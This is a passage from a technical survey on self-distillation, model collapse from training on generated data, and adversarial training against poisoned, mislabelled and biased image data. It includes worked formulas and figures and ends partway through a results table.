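The analyses so far reuse the original inputs. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies a loop that is closer to training on generated data. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later model learns from a fresh set of inputs labelled by the model before it. No round after the first uses the original labels or adds any noise.

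The linear model has more features (p) than examples (n), with p/n = 1 + τ and τ > 0. Many sets of weights then fit the labels perfectly, and training selects the smallest. A student can therefore recover only the part of the teacher's weights that its n examples determine, and it sets the rest to zero. If it had at least as many examples as features, it would copy the teacher exactly, and the loop would have no effect.

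Suppose the inputs have variance s in one strong direction and variance 1 in every other, and the true signal lies along the strong direction with squared size r². The noise on the original labels has variance σ². After t rounds beyond the first fit, the risk on large datasets is the sum of two terms:

R_t = B_t + V_t

The signal loss is

B_t = r² s · (1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))²

and the noise term follows the recursion

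V_0 = σ²/τ + τ s r²/(s + τ)²

V_t = V_(t−1)/(1 + τ) + τ r² s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2)

Each fit keeps a share s/(s + τ) of the signal, which is close to 1 when s is large because almost any sample of inputs reveals the strong direction. Noise points in random directions, so each new sample keeps only n/p, or 1/(1 + τ), of the noise's squared size. The last part of V_t is a small amount of signal that each refit scatters into other directions.

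Take s = 25, τ = 1, r² = 1 and σ² = 1, so that there are two features for every example. Each fit keeps 25/26 of the signal, or about 96%, while the noise term halves in each round before the small addition. The first fit gives

B_0 = 25 × (1 − 25/26)² = 0.037

V_0 = 1 + 25/26² = 1.037

and one round of self-distillation gives

B_1 = 25 × (1 − (25/26)²)² = 0.142

V_1 = 1.037/2 + 25³/26⁴ = 0.5185 + 0.0342 = 0.553

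The same steps give the remaining rows:

| Model | Signal loss | Noise term | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.037 | 1.037 | 1.074 |
| After round 1 | 0.142 | 0.553 | 0.695 |
| After round 2 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| After round 3 | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.710 |

The first two rounds reduce the risk by 43%, and the third reverses part of that reduction. After the fifth round the risk is 1.18, higher than at the start. If the loop continues indefinitely, the weights shrink to zero and the risk approaches 25, the risk of a model that always predicts zero.

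How much of the signal survives depends on the variance of its direction. A direction with variance 2 keeps two thirds of its signal at each fit. After the first fit and two rounds, it has 30% left, compared with 89% for the direction with variance 25. A feature that appears in very few inputs usually has low variance, so repeated fitting will tend to erase the tail of the distribution along with the noise. This follows from Wu and colleagues' formula, though they don't discuss rare cases in these terms.

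Estimating the risk of each round from the original noisy labels gives a way to decide when to stop. The theory assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve and are drawn independently for each round. A deep image classifier showed the same fall and rise in error when 40% of the original labels were wrong.

### Why a similar loop can cause collapse

Each model in this loop learns from the previous model's output, and the original labels never return. That also describes model collapse under replacement. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, analyse a very similar loop in linear regression, but there each generation adds fresh noise to the labels it produces. With more examples than features and no penalty, the error after n generations is approximately

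error on clean data + n · σ₀² · φ₀/(1 − φ₀)

where σ₀² is the variance of the noise that each generation adds and φ₀ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. In one of their set-ups, each generation has 300 features, 600 examples and a noise variance of 0.04, so φ₀ is 0.5 and each generation adds 0.04 to the error. Ten generations add 0.40. The error of a model trained on 1,000 clean examples is only about 0.004.

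These additions accumulate because each model trains on the previous model's errors as if they were correct. *Context Collapse* (2026) finds that the parameters in such a loop follow a random walk and that test error grows without limit.

Whether a loop adds noise depends on whether the student trains on the teacher's probabilities or on answers sampled from them. If a teacher gives a picture a 70% chance of being a dog and a 30% chance of being a cat, training the student on those probabilities adds no noise. Sampling a single label from them does, because the label will be "cat" about three times in ten. A language model generates text by sampling one word at a time, and the text contains only the sampled words, not their probabilities. In this respect, training on generated text is closer to the collapse loop than to classic self-distillation.

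Collapse can also happen without noise. Dohmatob and colleagues consider a case where each generation adds no noise but has fewer examples than features, and the inputs vary equally in all directions. If there are twice as many features as examples, each generation halves the squared size of the weights, and less than 0.1% of it remains after ten generations. The previous example lost signal in the same way, but its first model had learned from noisy labels, so early rounds also removed noise. Here the labels are perfect from the start, so every round makes the model worse.

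Dohmatob and colleagues stress that self-distillation differs from training on generated data in how much control the developer has. In self-distillation, the developer has labels from the true distribution and can tune each round against them. Generated data usually comes from the web, and the developer who collects it had no influence on how earlier models produced it.

### Rounds that never raise the risk

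With enough control, a developer can rule out the rise in risk altogether. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, prove that self-distillation on the original inputs never raises the risk if each round uses the best possible ξ. The reason is simple. A weight of zero returns the current model unchanged, so the best weight can't do worse. The more informative result is a formula for the gain:

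best ξ = −(λ/2) · R′(λ)/D(λ)

reduction in risk = (λ²/4) · R′(λ)²/D(λ)

R(λ) is the current model's risk and R′(λ) is its slope, or how fast the risk changes as the penalty increases. D(λ) is the average squared difference between the current model's predictions and those of a student trained only on those predictions. If a larger penalty would lower the risk, the slope is negative and the best weight is positive, so the student shrinks its parameters further. If the penalty is already too large, the best weight is negative and the student undoes some of the shrinkage. The earlier example with a noise variance of 9 has an average slope of −2 and an average D of 0.625, which again gives a weight of 1.6.

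Self-distillation improves a ridge model whenever the slope isn't zero. At the best penalty the slope is zero, so there is no gain. Self-distillation with another penalty may still beat the best-tuned ridge model, and did on two of the four real datasets that Dang and colleagues checked.

The guarantee holds over several rounds only if each round starts from the mixed labels of the previous round. If a developer instead mixes the original labels with the latest predictions each time, the risk can rise from one round to the next, because the previous model is no longer one of the options.

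The proof makes almost no assumptions about the inputs or the noise, but it requires the best ξ, which depends on true values that the developer doesn't have. Dang and colleagues show how to estimate ξ from the training data alone. The estimate becomes exact as the dataset grows, provided the training and test labels come from the same distribution.

### Errors that averaging preserves

A teacher's systematic errors violate that condition. If a labeller calls every husky a wolf, the pictures most similar to a husky are other huskies with the same wrong label, so averaging their labels does not correct the error.

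The linear model shows the same thing exactly. Suppose the labels contain a consistent error that is itself a weighted sum of the features, with weights b:

y_i = ⟨θ*, x_i⟩ + ⟨b, x_i⟩ + η_i = ⟨θ* + b, x_i⟩ + η_i

Every formula above still holds with θ* + b in place of θ*, so removing noise gives the student a better estimate of the wrong weights. If b lies along the strong direction in the example with s = 25, two rounds after the first fit remove 75% of the original random noise's squared size but only about 15% of the systematic error's. These theories therefore give little reason to expect distillation to correct a language model's systematic mistakes.

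Tuning on the same labels doesn't reveal a systematic error in them. If every label is 10% too high, so are the labels that the developer uses to choose ξ and the number of rounds. The estimated risk then measures agreement with the inflated labels.

The developer knows even less if the original labels are gone. In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) consider how to weight the predictions of a teacher f and a student g that has learned from f's predictions on fresh inputs. All the weight should go to f if the true labels are f's predictions plus random noise, and to g if they are g's predictions plus random noise. The inputs and both models' outputs are the same in either case, so no calculation based on them can find the right weight.

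A small set of correctly labelled examples solves this, however many features the models have, because the developer only has to measure the errors of two finished models on it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies another source of outside information, an external check on a model's generated answers. But using labelled examples only to choose a weight can't correct an error that f and g share. The two weights add up to one, so if both models are wrong by the same amount on an input, every mixture of them is wrong by that amount too.

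## Theory: what repeated training on generated data loses and what kept real data saves

Self-distillation keeps the real inputs, but when a language model trains on text written entirely by another model, whole subjects can go missing. Two theoretical results about repeating this process are both correct, but seem to contradict each other because they compare the model with different things. The first is that the error stays below a fixed limit even when almost all the data is generated, and the second is that a 1% share of generated data can stop a model from improving.

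### How each generation adds error

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three sources of error in repeated training on generated data. A finite sample misses parts of the distribution, a model may be too simple to represent the data, and training may fail to find the best parameters even when the model is capable enough.

A finite sample can miss rare material, such as a regional idiom or a rare disease. If one document in 1,000 concerns the disease, a sample of 1,000 documents has about a 37% chance of not mentioning it. If the sample misses the disease and each new dataset replaces the last, later models have no data from which to learn about it.

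If the sample does include the disease, the next one may still miss it. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training set exactly and writes 1,000 documents to train the next model. The chance that the disease has vanished is then about 53% after two samples and 84% after ten. In the remaining 16% of runs, it has become about six times as common on average, so its mean frequency across all runs is still 1 in 1,000 and doesn't reveal the loss.

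A larger dataset is less likely to miss a case of a given frequency, but there are always rarer cases that it can miss. Any case expected to appear once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of being absent, whether the dataset has a thousand documents or a trillion. Total collapse, where every document is the same, takes much longer than the loss of rare cases. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the sample size. With the amount of text now available, developers could train trillions of successive models before noticing it.

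The other two sources of error are a model's limited capacity and imperfect training. If people write mostly very good or very bad reviews, a model that can represent only one peak will write many lukewarm ones, and a more capable successor will learn from these as if people had written them. If imperfect training makes each model's output 2% less varied than its data, only 82% of the variety remains after ten generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that such biased estimation speeds up collapse, so sample sizes must grow faster to prevent it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that sampling error alone always leads to collapse in a simple language model trained only on generated data.

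### Replacement and accumulation

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare replacement with accumulation in the linear-regression loop that Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe analysed, where each generation adds fresh noise to its labels. Every generation has the same m inputs with d features, the noise has variance σ², and only the first batch of labels is real. After t generations, counting the first model as generation 1, the expected error is

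replacement: t · σ²d/(m − d − 1)

accumulation: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) · σ²d/(m − d − 1)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations follow.

The reason is easiest to see in the model's weights. Let w_t be the weights after generation t, and e_t the error that the noise in batch t would cause by itself. Under replacement, each model takes over the previous weights and adds a full dose of new error:

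w_t = w_(t−1) + e_t

Under accumulation, fitting the pooled data amounts to averaging the fits to the separate batches, since all the batches share the same inputs. The older batches average to the previous model. The new batch gives the previous model plus e_t, and it makes up only 1/t of the data, so

w_t = w_(t−1) + e_t/t

Squaring turns the factor 1/t into 1/t², and the sum of these terms is finite.

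Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, which could explain the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore consider a third scheme, in which the developer discards all the old data and uses the latest model to generate a dataset as large as the accumulated one. Generation t then adds 1/t of the original error, so the total grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

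| Generation | Replacement | Growing dataset, all generated | Accumulation | Generated share under accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 | 80% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 90% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 99% |

Accumulation also keeps the rare disease in the training data if a document in the original sample mentioned it. That document stays in the collection, so after ten generations at least one document in 10,000 still mentions the disease. If no original document mentioned it, repeated training on generated data cannot add it.

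### How general the bound is

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) shows that the same limit holds beyond linear regression, for a large family of standard statistical models that includes logistic regression. With enough data, the estimation error in all of these models behaves like an average of small independent contributions, which is the property the linear regression argument uses.

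Their result fixes the number of generations and lets the dataset grow, so it doesn't cover a loop that runs indefinitely on datasets of limited size. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, close this gap for maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. Language models train in approximately this way. For a model with d parameters and an allowed failure probability of δ, they require

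m ≥ c · (log t + 1)² · (log(7dt/δ))²

examples per generation. The distance from the true parameters after t generations is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

C · √(log(4d/δ)/m)

The constants c and C depend on the model family. The number of generations appears only inside logarithms in the first formula and not at all in the second, so even a very long loop needs only moderately larger batches.

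The theorem requires log-probabilities to change smoothly with the parameters near their true values. Different parameters must give different distributions, all of which give nonzero probability to the same outcomes, and the data must carry some information about every parameter. Barzilai and Shamir argue that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. For example, a language model gives every word a probability above zero. The information condition seems more doubtful for large networks, where many combinations of parameters produce almost the same output. That could make the constants in the bound too large for it to be useful.

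Without such conditions, accumulation can fail. Barzilai and Shamir construct families of distributions for which maximum likelihood works well on real data but collapses under repeated training on generated data, even though the real data stays in the training set. In one family, the second model has a substantial chance of being poor even though the first is excellent.

A training pipeline can also lose information before it fits the final model. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, study pipelines that first select the most relevant variables, as researchers do when they have 4,088 gene measurements for 71 samples. If a model supplied the labels, the selection favours the variables that most influence that model's predictions. Once the selection drops a relevant variable, no later fit to the selected variables can use it. Accumulation can prevent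 this if the relevant variables still rank above the others in the pooled data. If correlations among the variables have already reversed the ranking, more data makes the wrong ranking more certain.

Developers may also lack the computing power to train on all the data they have accumulated. If each model trains on a random sample of the growing collection, the error appears to level off, but Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody had proved this when they wrote.

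### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, consider a different situation. A linear model trains once on n examples, a share p of which come from a generator with a fixed error. When n is much larger than the number of features d, the model's error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

where c² is the average squared difference between the generator's labels and the true ones, leaving noise aside. The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The second doesn't depend on n. The generated examples all pull the model towards the generator's weights, and it settles a fraction p of the way there, however much data it has. This is the systematic error that averaging cannot remove.

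If σ² = 1, d = 100, c² = 1 (a poor generator) and 1% of the data is generated, the second term is 0.0001. With 10,000 examples the sampling error is 0.01, so the generated data makes almost no difference. With a million examples it doubles the error, and with 100 million the error is about 100 times what real data would give.

Any share of generated data, however small, eventually stops the model from improving. At a share of 0.1%, the error levels off at one millionth, which equals the sampling error at 100 million examples. "Collapse" can therefore describe a model that is extremely accurate but no longer improving.

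Giving the generated examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, because any fixed weight leaves some error that more data can't remove. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that the best weight falls to zero as the dataset grows. In their analysis of a simplified neural network, poor generated data generally harms larger models more, though this tendency can reverse once the model has more parameters than there are examples.

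### Why both results hold

The accumulation bound compares the latest model with the first one, which had the same real data. The strong model collapse result compares a model with one trained on the same number of examples, all of them real. A single run can therefore do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

In the regression loop with σ² = 1, d = 100 and 1,101 examples per generation, the first model's error is 0.1. After ten generations of accumulation the error is only slightly worse, at 0.155. But the dataset now has 11,010 examples, and if all of them were real the error would be about 0.009, so the model's error is 17 times what it should be. The nine generated batches have added no information, and the model would be more accurate without them.

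Schaeffer and colleagues trace much of the dispute over model collapse to differences in how the term is defined. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions. In linear regression, accumulating data counts as collapse if the word means any increase in error over training on real data alone, or a change in how error falls as data grows, but not if it means error that grows without limit. Replacing data counts as collapse under all three definitions.

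They also describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who trained it described this result as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

One loop can also fail in two unrelated ways. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to m samples from the previous curve. The spread shrinks towards zero, so the tails disappear. Meanwhile, the centre drifts at random, and its expected squared distance from the true centre grows by σ²/m per generation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the growing error comes from the drift rather than the lost tails. *Context Collapse* proves that collapse happens with probability 1 in such simple loops unless the developer keeps the old data or the datasets grow fast enough. This strengthens earlier results, which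 were about averages over many runs.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic growth in error is unlikely in practice because developers don't delete their old data. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, but this argument doesn't depend on that paper's theorem. They do expect models to lose rare cases, but say it is unclear how many and how quickly. The accumulation bound doesn't answer this because it applies to average error, and a model can fail on one document in 1,000 with hardly any effect on the average.

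### What a different learning rule can change

The accumulation results assume that the developer treats every example alike. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, examine whether another rule would do better when nobody can tell which examples are generated. In their first problem, the learner estimates the average of a distribution. After an initial real batch, every new batch contains a share p of examples generated from the learner's previous estimate, and the rest are real. If the learner averages everything it has seen, its expected squared error after t rounds falls roughly in proportion to

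1/t if p is below one half

1/t^(2(1 − p)) if p is above one half

When most of the data is real, halving the error takes about twice the number of training rounds already run. It takes four times that number when 75% of the data is generated and 32 times when 90% is. With only generated data, the error rises and levels off at π²/6 (about 1.64) times its starting value.

This result is more hopeful than strong model collapse, where a 1% share of generated data is enough to stop progress. Here the generator is the learner's own last estimate, which improves as real data arrives, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues give the generator a fixed error. When they let it learn from new real data in every round, its original error also faded, by a factor of p² per round. In their experiments, however, training on only the real part of the data gave an even lower error.

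Unequal weights sometimes give a lower error than equal weights. At p = 100%, the learner should ignore everything after the first batch, which lowers the error factor from 1.645 to 1. Amin and colleagues prove that unequal weights also lower the error at some values of p below 100%. Their scheme gives the first batch full weight and each later batch a weight of 1 − p, so at 90% contamination a later batch counts for a tenth as much as the first. The proof doesn't establish how high p must be before this helps.

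If the developer can tell real data from generated data, a short calculation gives the best weights for one simple loop. In each round, the developer collects a fresh real batch, has the previous model generate a batch of the same size, and discards everything older. Let v be the squared error of an average over one real batch, and w the weight on that batch. The squared error after round t is

V_t = w²v + (1 − w)²(V_(t−1) + v)

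The second v is the sampling noise in the generated batch. In the long run the error settles at

V = v · (w² + (1 − w)²)/(1 − (1 − w)²)

V is smallest at w = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, where it equals 0.618v. Equal weights give 0.667v, and the latest real batch alone gives v. Generated data helps here because the previous model retains information from real batches the developer has discarded.

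Amin and colleagues find a sharper failure in classification, where the usual rule is to choose the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. When more than half of the new labels come from the previous classifier, this rule can stop producing better classifiers, even in the simple task of finding the point on a line that separates two classes. Suppose the previous classifier labels huskies as wolves and supplies 60% of the new labels. Most new huskies are then labelled "wolf", and a classifier that minimises mistakes on those labels will tend to repeat the error.

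They prove that other algorithms can reach the correct answer at any level of contamination, if computing time doesn't matter. These algorithms may consult the earlier classifiers as well as the data, which helps because real labels contain no mistakes in this set-up. If a husky is labelled "dog" and the previous model would have labelled it "wolf", the label must be real and therefore correct. Human labels contain mistakes in practice, so a disagreement would be weaker evidence that the label is correct.

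### How much human data is enough

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (*Preventing Model Collapse*, 2026) look for a ratio of human to generated data that keeps repeated training stable when both kinds arrive continuously. They model training as a gradual shift in the model's probabilities, which human data pulls back towards the human distribution.

Their main change from earlier work is in how they measure distance. Take two distributions over 10,000 words, each spread evenly over a different half of the vocabulary. They have no word in common, yet the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between their lists of probabilities is only 0.02, and it shrinks further as the vocabulary grows. A bound in terms of that distance can therefore look reassuring when the model is badly wrong. The Fisher-Rao distance between distributions θ and φ is

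arccos( Σ_i √(θ_i φ_i) )

For the two halves of the vocabulary this is π/2, its largest possible value, however many words there are.

With this distance, the amount of human data the theorem requires rises steeply as the rarest outcome becomes rarer. If the model samples from its unmodified probabilities and the rarest outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the condition requires more than two million human examples per generated one. No developer could meet that ratio. The paper describes its result as a minimum, but the theorem proves only that this much human data is enough, and the smallest sufficient ratio remains unknown. The accumulation results show that average error can stay within a fixed limit while the human share falls towards zero.

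### Forgetting and replay

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, connect collapse with continual learning through a new definition of forgetting. A model's own predictions contain nothing that it hasn't already learned, so training on them should not change its predictions on average. If it does, the model has lost something. They write this condition as

q = q*_k

where q is the model's predicted distribution over future data, and q*_k is the average of that distribution after k updates on data that the model generated itself. The size of the difference measures the model's tendency to forget.

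They prove that an exact Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, satisfies the condition. Suppose such a learner starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees two heads and one tail. It now gives heads a probability of 3/5. If it generates another toss and updates on the result, a head raises this probability to 4/6 and a tail lowers it to 3/6. The average, weighted by the learner's own probabilities, is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5, the same as before. Neural networks update their parameters by approximate steps, and in experiments by Sanati and colleagues they failed the condition in every kind of task.

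Under this definition, a model has forgotten something if training on its own output changes it on average. Sanati and colleagues themselves call this explanation of collapse "tautological", and it doesn't predict how fast a model will deteriorate. The change can also be helpful, as when the early rounds of self-distillation remove noise and make a model's predictions more accurate. In Sanati and colleagues' experiments, training was most efficient with a moderate amount of forgetting.

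The link between forgetting and collapse suggests treating collapse with replay, the standard remedy for forgetting. A developer who stores all the real data and mixes it into every later training set is accumulating data, so the same bounds apply under the same conditions. The real data need not reach every model directly. In a study of networks of models that learn from one another, Wu and colleagues prove that a model trained only on generated data can avoid collapse if its source learns only from stable sources.

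Generative replay, in which a model generates the old examples, corresponds to the loop with the golden-ratio weights. Its error settles at 0.618v at best, whereas storing ten real batches and averaging them would give 0.1v. Most of this gap comes from sampling. If the developer passes on the previous estimate itself, instead of examples drawn from it, and gives the real batch in round t a weight of 1/t, the error after ten rounds is also 0.1v, with no stored data. This is distillation in its simplest form. It matches storing the real batches exactly here because a single number summarises all the earlier batches, but a neural network's predictions on new inputs may leave out much of what its old data contained.

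## Experiments: adversarial training on perturbed, mislabelled and generated data

In theory, adversarial training should counter small changes to the inputs, but it is not guaranteed to counter wrong labels or missing cases. Experimental results mostly match this, but they also show that adversarial training works much better with millions of generated images than with real photographs alone, which the theory did not predict.

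All the experiments described here use images. Most use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten equal classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. An equivalent test for text is harder to design because a word can't be changed by 3% the way a pixel can, and replacing a word may change the right answer.

### Slightly altered photographs

Tao and colleagues tested their theorem with ResNet-18, a common image classifier. They made six altered copies of the CIFAR-10 training set, changing no pixel's value by more than 8/255 of its range and leaving every label correct. The changes gave the network false or exaggerated cues to the label.

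The network classified 94.6% of unaltered test photographs correctly after ordinary training on the original set. After ordinary training on the altered copies, its accuracy was between 9% and 61%, with five of the six results below 16%. Adversarial training on the same copies raised accuracy to between 83% and 87%.

On the original, untampered data, adversarial training reached 85.2% accuracy, about nine points below ordinary training, and made nearly three times as many errors. A variant called FAT narrowed the gap to about seven points and protected the network about equally well.

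Adding random noise to the photographs during training had almost no downside but hardly helped. Accuracy on the altered copies was between 11% and 63%. Random noise rarely cancels a planted cue, whereas the inner search of adversarial training looks for the change that would make the cue misleading.

A developer also has to choose the right kind of budget. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions*, compared a budget that limits the change to each pixel to 8/255 with one that limits the total change to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With the per-pixel budget, accuracy was 75% and 79% on two datasets altered within the same per-pixel limit, but 10% to 60% on four altered within the total limit. With the total budget, accuracy was 77% to 81% on those four datasets, but 13% and 41%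 on the other two.

The theorem explains why a mismatch can be so harmful. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each). Changing every number by 8/255 gives a total change of 1.74, more than three times the total limit of 0.5. Conversely, a total change of 0.5 can be concentrated in a few pixels, changing their values by much more than 8/255. In both cases, the original photograph can lie outside the neighbourhood that the network has learned to handle.

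Protection against visible changes at test time can be just as narrow. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) further trained three classifiers with coloured, semi-transparent patterns laid over half the photographs. The classifiers then coped with new arrangements of the patterns but not with new colours. Six people shown photographs with such patterns were right more than 93% of the time, however strong the pattern.

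Even with the right budget, adversarial training may not stop an attacker who expects it. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen et al., 2023) showed that perturbations designed to counter adversarial training weaken this defence. The result is compatible with the theorem, whose bound guarantees little if the alterations make the adversarial error high.

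Unaltered examples also help, if the developer can get them. Tao and colleagues added unaltered photographs of house numbers to an altered set, and accuracy improved under both ordinary and adversarial training. They recommend using unaltered data and adversarial training together.

### Wrong labels

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, found that adversarial training usually reduces the harm from label noise, even though it teaches the wrong label throughout a mislabelled image's neighbourhood.

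A mislabelled image tends to have correctly labelled images around it. Ordinary training can fit the wrong label by creating a small island around that image, where the network gives a different answer than it does nearby. Adversarial training teaches the network to give the right answer in the neighbourhood around each correctly labelled image, which leaves little room for the island. Zhu and colleagues illustrated this with 23 points on a plane, two of them mislabelled. The islands around those two points shrank as the search for adversarial perturbations took more steps, and were gone with four steps.

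This suggested a way to find suspect labels. Zhu and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on each training image and counted the steps until the network's prediction differed from the given label, stopping at ten for CIFAR-10. For a typical image of a dog with the right label, the prediction may still match the label after all ten steps. If the image were labelled "cat", the count might be only one, or zero if the network already classifies it as a dog.

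The experiments covered noise rates from 10% to 40%. With ordinary training, the network eventually fitted the wrong labels as well as the right ones. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images rose and then fell, with larger falls at higher noise rates. With adversarial training, the network continued to fit the right labels much better than the wrong ones, and most of the late fall in accuracy disappeared. Accuracy on handwritten digits stayed close to its level without noise, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still lower at higher noise rates.

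The step count also worked on a fairly systematic kind of noise, in which every mislabelled image of one class gets the label of the same neighbouring class. At a noise rate of 40%, the step count separated right and wrong labels well, while the loss, the usual signal for finding wrong labels, was about the same for both. However, the right label was still the most common one in each class. The smoothing effect depends on correct neighbours outnumbering wrong ones, so it should fail once a systematic error becomes the majority.

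Zhu and colleagues found that a low count can indicate a rare image as well as a wrong label. Examples include an oddly shaped 8 and a deer against a confusing background. They present the count as a useful way to tell typical examples from unusual ones, but a developer who discarded every image with a low count would lose some rare images along with the mislabelled ones.

Their own method corrects labels instead of discarding images. It replaces a label with the network's prediction if the image survives fewer than two steps and its loss is among the highest 20% in its batch. A correctly labelled image of an unusual deer could therefore be relabelled as a horse if the network mistakes it for one. The 20% threshold also matched the noise rate in their experiment, and a developer would not normally know that rate.

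Adversarially trained networks can memorise wrong labels under some conditions. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, so that the only way to fit them was to memorise each image. Standard adversarial training failed to do this. However, a popular variant called TRADES fitted nearly 100% of the random labels, even on adversarially altered training images. For each example, TRADES minimises

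loss(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of [ KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) ]

where f(x) is the network's set of probabilities for image x, y is the label, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The label appears only in the first term, which uses the unaltered image. The network can therefore memorise the labels of the original images first and extend each answer to the surrounding neighbourhood later. Standard adversarial training has to do both at once, and Dong, Xu and colleagues found that its gradients change too abruptly for this to work. When they began with unaltered images and phased in the adversarial ones, it memorised the random labels too.

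Standard adversarial training thus resists label noise at least partly because it is hard to carry out. Zhu and colleagues used this method, so their results may not apply to TRADES, which most recent work with generated images uses.

Dong, Xu and colleagues also compared two ways to handle labels that no longer fit the adversarially altered images. Their baseline's robust accuracy under a strong attack peaked at 47.7% and ended at 41.8%. When they filtered out examples with suspect labels, it peaked at 49.6% and ended at 48.5%. It was highest, peaking at 50.6% and ending at 49.6%, when they kept every example and discouraged predictions that differed much from a running average of the network's earlier ones. They attribute filtering's weaker result to the loss of training data.

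### Altered photographs with wrong labels

Real datasets can contain both perturbed images and wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues combined seven kinds of small perturbation with three kinds of label noise in CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test photographs, averaged over the seven perturbations.

| Training method | 60% wrong, at random | 40% wrong, from a similar class | 60% wrong, depending on the image |
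|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.3% | 18.5% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 58.3% | 76.4% | 14.8% |
| UNICON, a method for noisy labels | 42.9% | 45.4% | 39.6% |
| ERAT, a combined method | 84.7% | 86.0% | 84.2% |

Adversarial training alone worked fairly well on the first two kinds of noise but was no better than ordinary training on the third, where the errors were highly systematic. In that noisy training set, 27,634 of the 50,000 photographs had the same label, although only 5,000 belonged to that class. That one label therefore made up about three quarters or more of all the wrong labels. For many photographs, most of the similar images would have had the same wrong label, so smoothing would have reinforced the error.

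Zhang and colleagues propose ERAT, which adds a step that selects labels. Before each pass through the data, it compares every label with the network's current prediction and keeps the labels that agree best, taking a nearly equal number from each class. For the remaining photographs, it discards the labels and trains the network on its predictions instead. It also alternates between the two kinds of perturbation budget.

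ERAT succeeded on the third kind of noise because its equal quotas added outside information, namely the assumption that the true classes are of similar size. Its success is therefore consistent with the rule that no purely statistical method can detect a systematic error once it is in the majority. Most labels naming the other nine classes were still correct, and the quotas stopped the overused label from crowding them out. CIFAR-10 fits the assumption perfectly, but in a dataset where some classes are truly rare, equal quotas could favour wrong labels.

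ERAT also had an advantage because its perturbation budgets matched those of the attacks. Its average accuracy on the harder CIFAR-100 was 53% to 58%, compared with 70% on clean data.

### Misleading cues

For biased data, the result depends on whether the budget covers the misleading cue. Tao and colleagues, in their experiment with digits and vehicles, tested three networks on images with randomly chosen digits. Accuracy was about 49% after ordinary training, the same as guessing between two classes, and 49% to 52% after the earlier attempt at adversarial training with a uniform budget. It rose to between 89% and 91% with the custom budget, which covered only the digit.

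On test images where the digit still matched the label, the custom budget lowered accuracy from nearly 100% to about 91%. An ordinary test set with the same bias would therefore have made the better model look worse.

Adversarial training with a uniform budget can even increase reliance on a misleading cue. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that twenty adversarially trained classifiers relied on image backgrounds more than ordinary classifiers did. This may be because adversarial training drops any feature that the budget can reverse, as in the worked example. A change of 3% per pixel can't turn a green field into a beach, but it might hide the fine texture of a cow's coat. The classifier could then rely more on the grass.

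Adversarial training may also harm small groups. Tao and colleagues list as one of its limitations that it can widen differences in accuracy between groups, as earlier studies had found.

### Generated images as extra training data

Generated images have improved adversarial training considerably. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes them as arguably the most effective remedy so far for robust overfitting. The images come from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. The diffusion model is usually trained only on the same real photographs as the classifier.

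The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 8/255. The last column adds a technique that Huang and colleagues propose, called alignment.

| Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
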